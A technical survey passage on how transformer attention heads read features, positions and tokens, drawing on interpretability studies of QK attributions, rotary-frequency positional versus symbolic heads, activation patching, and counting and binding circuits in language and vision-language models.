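Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues traced this to two groups of heads. At the first "Sally", heads with first-name features as the query and title features as the key attend to the preceding "Aunt" and mark "Sally" as a token that follows "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", later heads attend to tokens with features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the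 aunt-or-uncle feature in the keys of these later heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic aunt names instead.

This is an induction mechanism whose heads read more than token identity. The first group acts as a previous-token head while matching a name with a title. Kamath and colleagues left out the effect of position, so the attributions don't show how much these heads also rely on distance.

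In a variant of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", a single read gate could not describe what the heads read. At the second "Mary", a feature for the current token matches a feature for "the token after Mary", as in ordinary induction. Separately, features for names of aunts and uncles at the query match the same features at the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the aunt-or-uncle feature, contribute little. The heads therefore make at least two comparisons at once and add the results.

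Sometimes where a head attends determines the model's answer. The model says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others attend when they don't. They had expected the model to recall the right colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of that. Both groups of heads read fairly similar features from "banana", and what they write depends on which group attends. Studying only the heads' values would therefore miss most of this mechanism.

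The same heads help to check sums. For "18+5=23", a feature at "23" for numbers separated by intervals of five matches the "5" earlier in the sum. The head seems to compare this property with the digit "5", even though the task is arithmetic. Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that the model first computed the total.

QK attributions explain a key's score, but a score alone doesn't determine how much attention the key gets, because the softmax compares it with the scores at all other positions. With only two positions, a key with a score of 4 gets 95% of the attention if the other scores 1, and 2% if the other scores 8. Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions for the competing positions too, but have to look for the important ones by hand. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, a study from January 2026, deals with the same problem when it scores features by their weights.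 It classes a feature as a query specialist only if the feature's top few keys receive more than a set share of some head's attention after the softmax.

### The same head across many texts

An explanation of one prompt may give a false idea of what a head usually does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that combines feature attributions with examples from a broad range of text. Researchers can use it to find a head through one behaviour and then look for other behaviours of the same head.

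Some heads become easier to understand this way. One induction head attends from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". The query feature represents a vowel sound at the end of a line, and the key feature represents a line break after a similar sound. The head copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would, but its query and key match similar sounds rather than identical tokens.

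Another head had seemed to measure the width of a line of text, attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also joins the two parts of years, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of long words that the tokenizer splits. Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, so an input profile with one entry per head would leave out two of them. Even the description of the year behaviour is incomplete, because the head attends strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones.

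A third head attends to things that don't belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences listing four cities in a country and one city elsewhere, followed by the country's name. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. This happens because the head's query and key projections make the vectors for a country and its own cities dissimilar. Their average cosine similarity is 0.17 in the residual stream and −0.47 after the projections, while for cities in other countries the similarity after the projections is close to 0.

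This head was much harder to follow on ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The strongest pair of features was Ivory Coast at "Ivory" (the query) and Zambia at "a" (the key). Luger and colleagues found an earlier head that attends from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and writes Zambian features at "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

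This is key composition in a large language model, and neither the attention pattern nor the tokens would have revealed it. Classifying a head by the tokens it attends to can therefore be misleading, since this head read what another head had written at the position it attended to.

Luger and colleagues could not fully describe this head or some others. One head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions also matches speakers in dialogues and labels in sentiment tasks. The features involved are nearly at right angles to one another in the stream, but the head's key projection brings them close together. The researchers suspect the head has one general function spread over many directions. If so, a short list of feature pairs would describe it poorly.

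Researchers can at least measure how much such a summary leaves out. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space of queries and keys into low-rank parts that correspond to readable information, such as semantic categories. Each part contributes a definite amount to the attention score, and the rest of the score is unexplained. Researchers can also train the model further so that there is less to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), accounting for 90% of the influence between features took 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in a model with sparse attention than in ordinary GPT-2. But the additional training may change what the heads read, so an explanation of the sparse model may not hold for the original.

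## Telling positional from symbolic heads by shuffling the input

Explaining a head through feature pairs takes a learned dictionary and much inspection by hand. Shuffling the input takes less work and can show whether a head attends by position or by content. A head attends by position if its attention stays on the same places after the shuffle, and by content if its attention follows the items to their new places. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, developed this idea into two definitions, a theorem and a pair of scores, and applied the scores to five language models.

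### Attention that stays and attention that moves

Fix one position as the query and write $L(x_j, j)$ for the score, before the softmax, that a head gives to the vector $x_j$ at an earlier position $j$. Let $\pi$ be any reordering of the earlier positions. The head is positional on this input if, for every $\pi$ and $j$,

$$L(x_{\pi(j)},\, j) = L(x_j,\, j),$$

so a position keeps its score whichever vector stands there. The head is symbolic if

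$$L(x_j,\, \pi(j)) = L(x_j,\, j),$$

so a vector keeps its score wherever it stands.

Swapping the 5 with the second 1 in the earlier example, [1, 5, 1, 2], gives [1, 1, 5, 2]. The final 2 is the query. The table shows the scores of three possible heads for the first three positions.

| Head attends to | Scores for 1, 5, 1 | Scores for 1, 1, 5 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous position | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | Positional |
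| Any 5 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | Symbolic |
| Any 1, more strongly if it is near | 1/3, 0, 1 | 1/3, 1/2, 0 | Neither |

The last head resembles a categorical head in a Transformer Program, which compares tokens but breaks ties by distance. Such a head is not purely symbolic on inputs with repeated tokens, even though its key gate selects only `tokens`.

Both definitions concern only the keys and don't restrict the query. A head that reads a 3 at the current position and attends three places back is positional, even though the 3 is a token. The closest equivalent to this distinction in a Transformer Program is therefore the key gate.

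### Why a focused head cannot be both

If a head is both positional and symbolic, it gives equal attention to all earlier positions. We can get from the score of $x_j$ at position $j$ to the score of $x_k$ at position $k$ in two steps. Replacing $x_j$ with $x_k$ at position $j$ doesn't change the score, because the head is positional. Moving $x_k$ to position $k$ doesn't change it either, because the head is symbolic. All earlier positions therefore have the same score, and the softmax gives them equal attention.

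Urrutia and colleagues prove that this also holds approximately. If $\lambda_j$ is the actual score at position $j$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\lambda) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,j}\big[L(x_{\pi(j)}, j) - L(x_j, j)\big]^2 + \mathbb{E}_{\pi,j}\big[L(x_j, \pi(j)) - L(x_j, j)\big]^2 ,$$

where the averages run over all reorderings and all earlier positions. The first term measures how far the head is from positional behaviour and the second how far it is from symbolic behaviour. For the previous-position head in the table, the variance is 2/9, the first term is 0 and the second is 4/9. If both terms are small, the scores can hardly vary.

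The bound leaves out the query's own position, so a head that attends almost entirely to that position can meet both definitions, as long as it treats all earlier positions alike.

### Rotary position encoding

All five models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which adds no position vector to the residual stream. Each head instead groups the dimensions of its queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score becomes

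$$S_{ij} = \sum_t |q_t|\,|k_t|\,\cos\!\big(\theta_t\,(i-j) + \varphi_t\big).$$

Here $q_t$ and $k_t$ are the parts of the query and key in pair $t$, $\varphi_t$ is the angle between them before rotation, and $\theta_t$ is the frequency (the rotation per position). Position enters only through the distance $i-j$.

If $\theta_t$ is close to zero, the cosine hardly changes with distance, so the term depends on content. A head without position encoding has only such terms and is always symbolic. If all the keys have the same $k_t$, only distance can make their scores differ, so the term is positional. A head can contain both kinds of term.

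Gemma-2-2b-it, the model that Urrutia and colleagues studied most closely, has 26 layers with eight heads each and 128 frequencies per head. The fastest frequency turns by one radian per token and completes a circle in about six tokens, while the slowest takes more than 58,000 tokens.

### Swapping names and colours in Gemma

Each prompt contained 256 lines such as "Alice likes the color Red", a question about one person's colour, and an answer that stopped just before the colour. Urrutia and colleagues measured attention from the last token. They chose this task because a model could plausibly find the right line by the person's name, the line's position in the list, or both.

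They treated each line as a block, picked nine evenly spaced blocks and swapped them in pairs. If $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the average attention weights in two blocks before a swap, and $d'_i$ and $d'_j$ are the averages at the same places afterwards, the swap contributes

$$s_{\text{pos}} = \cos\big[(d'_i, d'_j),\,(d_i, d_j)\big], \qquad s_{\text{sym}} = \cos\big[(d'_i, d'_j),\,(d_j, d_i)\big].$$

Each of the head's final scores is a weighted average over swaps, in which swaps between blocks with very different attention count most.

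The two scores don't add up to 1. Suppose two blocks have attention weights of 0.03 and 0.01, and swapping the blocks leaves the weight at each position unchanged. The head has behaved purely positionally, so its positional score is 1, but its symbolic score is still 0.6 because (0.03, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.03) point in fairly similar directions. A middling score can therefore mean that the attention is diffuse, not that the head mixes two strategies.

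Heads in Gemma's early layers mostly had high positional scores, and those in late layers tended to be more symbolic. A third-party summary of the 2026 conference version, *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention in Transformers*, gives a median positional score of 0.83 for layers 1–13 and 0.56 for layers 14–26, with the symbolic scores reversed. It also gives a correlation of −0.91 between the two scores. Given the theorem, we would expect some negative correlation among heads with focused attention. The other four models were two sizes each of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.

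The profile also depends on the question. When the prompt asked about the first line, symbolic behaviour predominated, but the balance gradually shifted to positional behaviour as the line asked about moved towards the end of the list. So labelling a head "positional" or "symbolic" describes it on a particular input, and the label might change with a different question.

Urrutia and colleagues then scored each frequency separately, as if it were its own small head. The pattern is clearest in the first head of layer 12. The scores below come from four sample swaps per frequency that they printed, and the tokens per turn follow from their formula for the frequencies.

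| Frequency number | Tokens per full turn | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 6 | 0.60–0.99 | 0.95–1.00 |
| 83 | About 2,470 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 127 (slowest) | About 58,500 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In heads throughout the model, slow frequencies behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally. Which frequencies count as moderately fast depends on the length of the input. Across a list of 256 lines of at least five tokens each, frequency 83 makes a little over half a turn, so every line gets a different angle.

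At the fastest frequencies, some heads scored high on both measures, and their attention was nearly uniform, as the theorem requires. The averaging may contribute to these high scores. A line of text is about as long as one full turn of the fastest frequency, so averaging over a block would smooth out much of the rotation's effect within it.

The layer-12 head scored fairly high overall on both the positional and symbolic measures. Its slowest frequencies had the largest norms and made it look symbolic, while a range of intermediate frequencies added positional behaviour. A single read gate could not describe this head or the "Aunt Mary Sue" heads.

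### Restricting a head to one frequency

The match between frequency and behaviour in Gemma is only a correlation. To test whether frequency limits what a head can do, Urrutia and colleagues trained tiny transformers with one layer, one head and a single frequency, which they varied. The inputs had 32 tokens followed by a query.

In the index task, the query is a number and the model must return the item at that position. A purely symbolic head can't do this, because reordering the earlier items changes the correct answer but not the head's output. A positional head can do it by giving every item the same key and rotating the query by an amount that depends on the requested position $j$. The score at position $i$ is then $\cos(\theta(j-i))$, which peaks at $i=j$. If $\theta$ is too small, neighbouring positions get almost the same score. If it is larger than a full turn divided by the input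 length, the score can peak at more than one position.

In the retrieval task, the query is a symbol that occurs once earlier in the input, paired with a number, and the model must return the pair. A simple head that behaves positionally must fail at this task because it keeps attending to the same place when the pair moves. This result depends on the head being simple. Urrutia and colleagues construct a small counterexample in which an MLP after a positional head computes the answer.

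The trained models behaved as the constructions predict. They learned the index task only with relatively high frequencies and the retrieval task only with low ones. In the models trained on the index task, the keys came to point in a single direction, and the direction of each query came to depend on the requested position. The keys and queries of the layer-12 head in Gemma are arranged similarly at a frequency where the head behaves positionally.

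Index models with too low a frequency did worst when the answer was in the middle of the input, because a middle position has close competitors on both sides, while an end position has them on only one. Retrieval models with too high a frequency did best in the middle. Urrutia and colleagues compare the index result to "lost in the middle", the tendency of language models to overlook information halfway through a long prompt, but a one-head model is weak evidence about the cause of that problem.

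In another task, the model must find the last occurrence of a symbol that appears at least twice. No simple head that is purely positional or purely symbolic can solve this task, and models with one frequency failed. A model with two frequencies succeeded when one was zero and the other was not too high. It uses the zero frequency to find the matching symbols and the other to favour the nearer one. A Transformer Program favours the nearer one through its tie-breaking rule.

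These experiments show that frequency can control what a one-head model learns. Urrutia and colleagues did not block any frequencies in Gemma, which has MLPs and 128 frequencies available to each head.

### A number task and a letter task

A second study, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026), tracked the scores during training. It used a 12-layer transformer with rotary encoding and one head per layer, trained on each of two tasks. Both tasks require the model to follow a chain of one to four steps, or hops, through a 17-token input.

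In the number task, each digit is the number of places to step back. For c, a, d, 3, 1, 2, the model starts at the final 2, steps back two places to the 3, then three places to the c, which is the answer. In the letter task, each token is a pair, and its second letter is the first letter of the next pair to visit. For a4, b7, ca, eb, dc, the chain runs from dc to ca to a4.

At the start of training, every head scored high on both measures, because random weights produce nearly uniform attention. Accuracy peaked only once the heads had become pure, scoring high on one measure and low on the other. The number task needed both positional and symbolic heads, while the letter task needed only symbolic ones.

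The heads work through the number task from the far end of the chain. In the example, the head in layer 0 attends from the 3 to the c and copies it. It also attends from the final 2 to the 3, but copies nothing because there is no letter there yet. A later layer attends to the same place and copies the c that is now there. The attention is positional throughout, but whether a head copies anything depends on the content at the position it attends to, which the scores do not measure.

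Once the answer has reached the final token, the remaining layers preserve it by attending to that token. They could do this positionally or symbolically, and in the trained models they scored as symbolic. Since swaps leave the final token in place, these scores presumably reflect how the small amount of attention on other tokens moves.

Each extra hop in the number task needs another positional head, and these heads appeared one after another, so the model learned one-hop inputs first, then two, three and four. In the letter task, every input depended on the last symbolic head to appear, which was in the final layer, so the model learned all chain lengths at nearly the same time.

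The frequencies fit the earlier results. In the number model, the weighted average frequency was between 0.87 and 1 radian per token in the first four layers and about 0.005 in the last seven. In the letter model, it was 0.09 in the first layer and below 0.012 in the others. But each task had only one trained model, so the heads might appear in a different order in another run.

### Longer inputs

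Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues also predicted which mechanism would cope better with longer inputs. They constructed one-frequency heads for a single hop of each task and calculated how far the highest attention score can exceed the second highest at input length $n$:

$$\Delta_{\text{number}} \le \min\left\{1-\cos\theta,\ \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\right\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{letter}} \le 1-\cos(\omega - n\theta).$$

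Here $\omega$ is a full turn divided by the number of letters. The positional head has to distinguish all $n$ positions on one circle, so as $n$ grows, some wrong position must come close to the right one. The symbolic head only has to distinguish the letters, whose number stays fixed, and the rotation disturbs it little if $\theta$ is small. With eight letters and the trained letter model's average frequency in layer 2, the symbolic head's bound falls from 0.26 at 17 tokens to 0.13 at 100, while the positional head's bound falls from 0.07 to 0.002.

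To test this, they added irrelevant tokens to the start of the inputs and kept the answer at its usual distance from the end. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 tokens, about 50 times the training length. The number model barely generalised.

The formula predicts the right direction but isn't a description of the trained letter model. At the frequency used above, its bound reaches zero at about 290 tokens, far short of 850. The trained model has many frequencies and layers, and evidently uses more than the one-frequency construction.

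The researchers then gave one-hop versions of both tasks to three commercial language models, with reasoning switched off. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent.

| Length | GPT-5.4, number | GPT-5.4, letter | GPT-5.5, number | GPT-5.5, letter | Claude Sonnet 3.7, number | Claude Sonnet 3.7, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98 | 96 | 55 | 87 | 40 | 92 |
| 32 | 45 | 99 | 23 | 96 | 15 | 88 |
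| 100 | 8 | 85 | 7 | 66 | 6 | 86 |
| 300 | 6 | 40 | 4 | 50 | 5 | 80 |

All three models did much better on letter questions than on number questions at length 32 and beyond. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of them already failed about half the number questions at length 12, so length can't be their only difficulty. The researchers also included only models that scored at least 85% on the letter task at length 16, with no such condition for the number task. And nobody measured these models' attention heads, so the models might fail at counting back through a prompt for other reasons.

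### Positions in programs and in language models

Early heads often select tokens by position, both in Gemma and in the Transformer Programs that Friedman and colleagues examined. In language models, heads become more symbolic with depth, whereas in the programs, positions remain the most common key for categorical heads at every layer.

The contrast shrinks if we include the numerical heads, which the shuffling test would not treat separately. Positional keys then fall from 29 of 48 heads in the first layer to 26 in the second and 13 in the third. The two trends are hard to compare beyond the first layers because the programs have three layers and the model in the shuffling test has 26. The tasks also differ, since several of the programs' tasks favour positions, while the colour question names a person.

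"Reading position" also means different things in the two designs. In a Transformer Program, `positions` is a stored variable that heads can copy and MLPs can use in arithmetic. In a model with rotary encoding, position enters as a rotation of queries and keys inside each head. The values are not rotated, so the head has no position vector to copy. Counting the head's inputs from the residual stream would therefore miss its use of position, as it would for the Discrete Transformer's distance bias.

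The rotation makes some operations easier, such as attending n positions back, where n is the number in the current token. A Transformer Program first needs an MLP to subtract n from the current position, as the handwritten reversal program does. A rotary head can do this without the MLP, because its query needs to encode only n and the rotation supplies the current position.

The choice of encoding may shape the early layers. Gu (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, describes how information tends to collect in a single head in shallow layers, and proves that this tendency is inherent in multiplicative encodings, which include rotary encoding. Other models keep position separate by design. The encoder in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) has one stream for meaning, one for absolute position and one for relative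 position, and its heads specialise into groups oriented towards structure and meaning. Its separate position streams are closer to a stored `positions` variable, though they have no read gates.

Even in a rotary model, later layers may contain information about position, because a causal mask lets a transformer infer positions from the number of visible tokens. Urrutia and colleagues swapped lines in the prompt, so the earlier layers recomputed everything a later head received. If an earlier component had written each line's place in the list into the residual stream, a later head that used this information in its keys would score as positional, just like one that relied on the rotation.

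The symbolic score also doesn't distinguish between sources. One head may match the name "Alice" itself, while another matches a copy of "Alice" that an earlier head moved to the end of the line. Both will follow the line when it moves, because swapping whole lines keeps each name with its colour. If researchers swapped single tokens, the copied name would stay with its old neighbour, and an induction head could look less symbolic than it is.

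The test also doesn't distinguish heads that read tokens from heads that read counts. Suppose an earlier component without a causal mask has written how often each token occurs in [1, 5, 1, 2]. The counts at the first three positions are 2, 1, 2. Swapping the 5 and the second 1 changes them to 2, 2, 1. The counts move with their tokens, so a head that attends to counts of 2 gets the same scores as a head that attends to 1s.

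## Intervening on heads that carry tokens and numbers

To tell a head that reads tokens from one that reads counts, which the shuffling test cannot do, researchers change a model's activations directly.

### Copying activations from one run to another

In activation patching, researchers run a model on a source prompt and save its activations. They then run the same model on a target prompt, replace one activation with the saved one, and let the rest of the computation continue. The replaced activation might be the output of one head at one position. If the answer changes as expected from the source prompt, the model uses the information in that activation.

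A well-chosen pair of prompts can also show what the information is. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses lists of pairs followed by a query. With names and colours, the source could be "Alice red, Bob blue, Alice", where the answer is red. A head might carry the slot that contains the answer (the first pair) or the colour itself. Two target prompts tell these apart:

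| Target prompt | Answer without patching | Answer if the head carries the slot | Answer if the head carries the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob blue, Alice red, Alice | Red | Blue | Red |
| Alice blue, Bob red, Alice | Blue | Blue | Red |

In that study, the heads that carried the token itself were spread over layers 2 to 6, much more widely than those that carried the slot.

Patching a head's query, key or value separately shows what the head uses for each, much as the three read gates do in a Transformer Program. An ordinary patch can affect every later component, but path patching changes only what one chosen component receives from the patched head.

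A subspace swap replaces only part of an activation. If $P$ projects vectors onto the subspace being tested, the new activation is

$$x' = x_{\text{target}} + P\,(x_{\text{source}} - x_{\text{target}}).$$

Everything outside the subspace keeps its target value.

Interventions test whether a model uses a piece of information, which composition scores and probes can't show. A composition score shows only that a later head could read an earlier head's output. A probe, a small model trained to predict something from activations, shows only that the information is present. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that in six open-weight models, a linear readout could find a count at the final token, but editing the count there almost never changed the answer.

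Patching also has limits. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a warning from Heimersheim and Nanda that patching shows a contribution under a particular setup, not the whole algorithm. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, describes it as a basis for "definitive causal claims". A patch can't reveal information that both prompts share, and disabling a head may have no effect if another head can perform the same function.

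### Finding the name that occurs once

Merullo and colleagues studied indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 small should complete a sentence about John and Mary with the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues had already found the circuit for this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), using activation and path patching. The duplicate-token heads read tokens as query and key, and the inhibition heads read the duplicate-token heads' output as their value. The mover heads use the inhibition heads' output in their query and copy a name as their value.

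Much smaller models can solve a simplified version of indirect object identification. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained models without MLPs or layer normalization on sequences such as "John, Mary, John", followed by a marker where the model must answer "Mary". With six names there are only 60 sequences, and every training batch contained all of them, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that a model can handle unseen combinations.

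A single head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. Two heads in one layer solved the task perfectly. The first mostly wrote the sum of the two names' vectors, and the second mostly wrote the correct name's vector minus the wrong name's, so adding the two outputs cancels the wrong name.

Adhikari also gave all the names the same vector, so that only their positions could affect attention. The first head still attended to the first two names, and the second still attended mainly to the third. Two heads that matched only positions would be enough here if one added the first two names and the other subtracted the third. Both would read positions as query and key, and tokens as value. Friedman and colleagues found that this combination was the most common in the first layer of the Transformer Programs they counted.

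The trained second head's attention also depends on the names. Averaged over all sequences, it attends to the third name and to whichever earlier name differs from it. The head can't be comparing the names to do this, because the marker's query is always the same, so the third name can't affect how the head divides its attention between the first two.

Averaging can produce the pattern anyway. Suppose the head attends only to the name it scores higher, and the sequence is A, B, B. If A scores higher, position 1 gets all the attention. If B scores higher, positions 2 and 3 get half each. On average, the name that occurs once gets 1/2 and each copy of the other gets 1/4.

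In a model with two layers and one head in each, the second head can read the first head's output. Adhikari subtracted that output from the second head's query, key or value input. Accuracy fell by about 100 percentage points for the query, 93 for the value and 27 for the key. The paper's abstract credits mainly queries and keys, but the drop was much larger for the value than for the key. A model that guessed between the two names would be right half the time, so an accuracy near zero means that the subtraction pushed the model towards wrong answers instead of just removing information.

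### Following a digit through a program

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied a task with numerical answers. Each input is a 17-line program that sets variables to digits or to other variables, and the model must find the value of one variable. If the program contains `b=8`, `q=b` and `z=q`, and the last line asks for `z`, the answer is 8. These chains of assignments have one to four steps, and the program's other assignments are distractors. The transformer has 12 layers with eight heads each.

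Training went through three phases. For the first 800 steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the model learned to give the number in the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut works fairly often because long chains tend to start early in the program. Much later, the model learned to follow the chains, and accuracy eventually passed 99.9%.

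Wu and colleagues looked for the heads that carry the digit by changing the number at the start of the chain and patching in activations from the changed program. Head 6.5 mattered most for the first step of the chain, and heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 for the next two. Three heads in layer 11 then moved the digit to the output position. Head 8.3 took part in both the second and third steps, so the model doesn't have a separate head for each step. These patches replace a head's whole output, so they show which heads carry the digit but not how the heads find it.

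The finished model still had the shortcut. When the answer was in the first line, the earliest layers moved the digit directly to the output position. Since every program has the same length, the first line is always at the same distance from the end, and a head could find it by position alone.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether digits and variable names occupy separate parts of the residual stream. They split the activations into 256 principal components and trained sparse classifiers to predict either the digit or the name. The classifiers selected 10 components for digits and 26 for names. Swapping only the digit components between programs had the intended effect 92.17% of the time, compared with 87.08% for the name components.

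The model probably represents the digits as categories, since the task never requires adding or comparing them. The numbers of components also match the ten possible digits and 26 possible names, as one-hot vectors would require. This may be a coincidence, since the numbers of components also depend on how strongly the classifiers favoured sparsity. A quantity could fit on a single dimension, but nothing in these experiments suggests that the model stores the digits that way.

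### Counting the characters in a line

Early causal studies of numbers in language models did not find heads that add. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Heads brought the first year to the end of the sentence, but MLPs did most of the comparison. Gould and colleagues described successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or 2 into 3 by moving one place along an ordered list of labels, not by adding up evidence from several positions.

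*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed causal evidence on counting. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, even though its input is tokens of varying lengths.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the model's average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 in the current line form a twisting curve, mostly within six dimensions. A linear probe predicts the count well, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the curve is not straight. Removing those six dimensions hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the current line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. Replacing the six-dimensional activation for 42 with the average for another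 count could change whether the model broke the line.

Some heads then compare this count with the width of the previous line. The query contains the current count, $i$, and the key, at the previous line break, contains the width, $k$. On a straight line, the score would be roughly the product $ik$, which has no peak when the two numbers are close. On a curve, a head can rotate one number relative to the other. In the simplest case, a circle, the score is

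$$S = \cos\!\big(\theta\,(k-i-\varepsilon)\big),$$

which peaks when $\varepsilon$ characters remain. (The model's actual curves are more complicated.) Several heads use different values of $\varepsilon$, because one head alone would, for example, respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters.

No head in a Transformer Program can do this, because its queries and keys must be categorical. On the curve, distant counts point in clearly different directions, as different categories do, so a head can match them. Neighbouring counts still point in similar directions, unlike the one-hot vectors of a category.

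The model builds the count from many heads, none of which produces it alone. In the first layer, each relevant head writes along a roughly straight line, and these outputs sum to a curve in the residual stream. Heads in the next layer refine it. The outputs of five first-layer heads together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and those of 11 heads across two layers reach 0.97. The swaps test the count subspace as a whole, so they are stronger evidence that the model uses the count than that any particular head computes it.

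Other models may count differently. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, shifting the count information at all the item positions changed the answer in three of the six models, by only 0.2 to 0.5 for each item added to the count. The count evidently builds up across the items in some models, but this experiment doesn't identify the heads responsible. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) attributes errors in counting repeated tokens to a failure of routing, which would also explain how a model can contain a count without using it in its answer.

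### Finding, relaying and reading a location

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) patches queries, keys and values separately in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text. Each image is a row of four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside, and the model has to name the letter inside one of the shapes.

The source and target images were chosen so that each kind of information would produce a different answer. Suppose the target question asks for the star, which is in panel 1 of the target image, and the source question asks for the heart. The heart is in panel 2 of the target image. In the source image, the heart is in panel 3 and the star is in panel 4. If the patch transfers the request for the heart, the model gives the letter in panel 2 of the target image. If it transfers the selected location, the model gives the letter in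 panel 3 of the target, and if it transfers the arrangement of the shapes, the letter in panel 4. If the patch copies the answer itself, the model gives a letter from the source image.

The search found 16 binding heads that locate the requested shape, 16 relay heads that carry its location to the end of the prompt, and 32 gaze heads that read the letter there.

| Heads | Part replaced | Main effect | Cases (%) |
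|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Query | Changes the requested shape | 81.0 |
| Binding | Key | Changes the arrangement of the shapes | 83.1 |
| Binding | Value | None | 95.4 |
| Relay | Query | None | 86.9 |
| Relay | Key | None | 99.2 |
| Relay | Value | Changes the selected location | 87.5 |
| Gaze | Query | Changes the selected location | 74.0 |
| Gaze | Key | None | 93.2 |
| Gaze | Value | Changes the letter | 93.7 |

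The binding query and key results come from separate sets of eight heads, mostly binding heads. Replacing the binding heads' values has no effect because those values carry locations, which are the same in both images. A binding head therefore matches content and returns a location, the reverse of what a gaze head does.

Gandikota and colleagues used a form of path patching to connect the binding heads to the relay heads. They patched the binding heads in one run and let only the relay heads of an otherwise unedited run read the result. The answer moved to the source's location in 89.0% of cases. When they kept the binding patch but restored the relay heads' original values, the original answer returned in 99.8% of cases.

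The three sets overlap little. The gaze set shares four heads with each of the other two, and no head is in both the binding and relay sets. Four is still more than the about 0.4 shared heads expected from random sets of these sizes, though sets drawn from neighbouring layers may be more likely to overlap.

Selecting heads by their attention patterns alone would have missed most of the binding and relay heads. An earlier ranking scored heads by how much they attended to the part of an image the model was describing. Its top 100 included 23 of the 32 gaze heads, but only four of the 16 relay heads and three of the 18 heads in the combined binding, query and key sets. When Gandikota and colleagues repeated the ranking on their own task, it still missed 13 of the relay heads and 12 of those 18.

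Changing an answer by patching a head doesn't show that the model needs that head. With the gaze heads blocked from reading the image, the model still answered correctly in 88.2% of cases, because earlier text positions had already read the letter. Blocking those positions as well reduced accuracy to 2.6%. The relay heads were necessary in the 8B model but not in the 32B model, where blocking them left every answer correct.

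In a longer task, several panels contained the requested shape and the model had to list their letters. It could keep track of its progress by counting its answers or by remembering the last panel it had used. Gandikota and colleagues took a source run that had listed letters from panels 2 and 4 and copied its activation at the last comma into a target run that had listed nothing. The target's matching panels were 1, 2, 3 and 6. A count of two would make the model skip two matches and answer from panel 3, while a memory of panel 4 would make it continue at panel 6.

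Activations from layers 13 to 18 mostly acted as a count, with the target answering from panel 3 in 77.8–90.8% of cases. With activations from layer 20, the target answered from panel 6 in 98.4% of cases. The binding heads set this later marker by matching the last letter written with its panel. When the researchers made these heads read an image in which that letter was one panel further right, the model skipped ahead accordingly in 84.2% of cases.

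## What the inputs of heads show about modular structure

In the vision-language model that Gandikota and colleagues studied, one set of heads finds a shape, another relays its location and a third reads the letter there. People who call this arrangement modular could mean any of three things. Composition means that later components read what earlier ones wrote. Separability means that components form groups with many connections within them and few between them. Reuse means that one group does the same job in several tasks.

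Composition is the easiest of these to find, and it implies the least about modular structure. If every component read the output of every earlier one, a network would have as much composition as possible and no separate groups. A group of components can also be nearly separate but serve only one task, or serve many tasks while staying connected to the rest of the network.

In Transformer Programs, Friedman and colleagues profiled 288 read gates in the second and third layers, and 163 of them select the output of an earlier head or MLP. If each layer had four MLPs, random gates would do so about 243 times. The trained programs therefore compose, but less than this crude baseline predicts.

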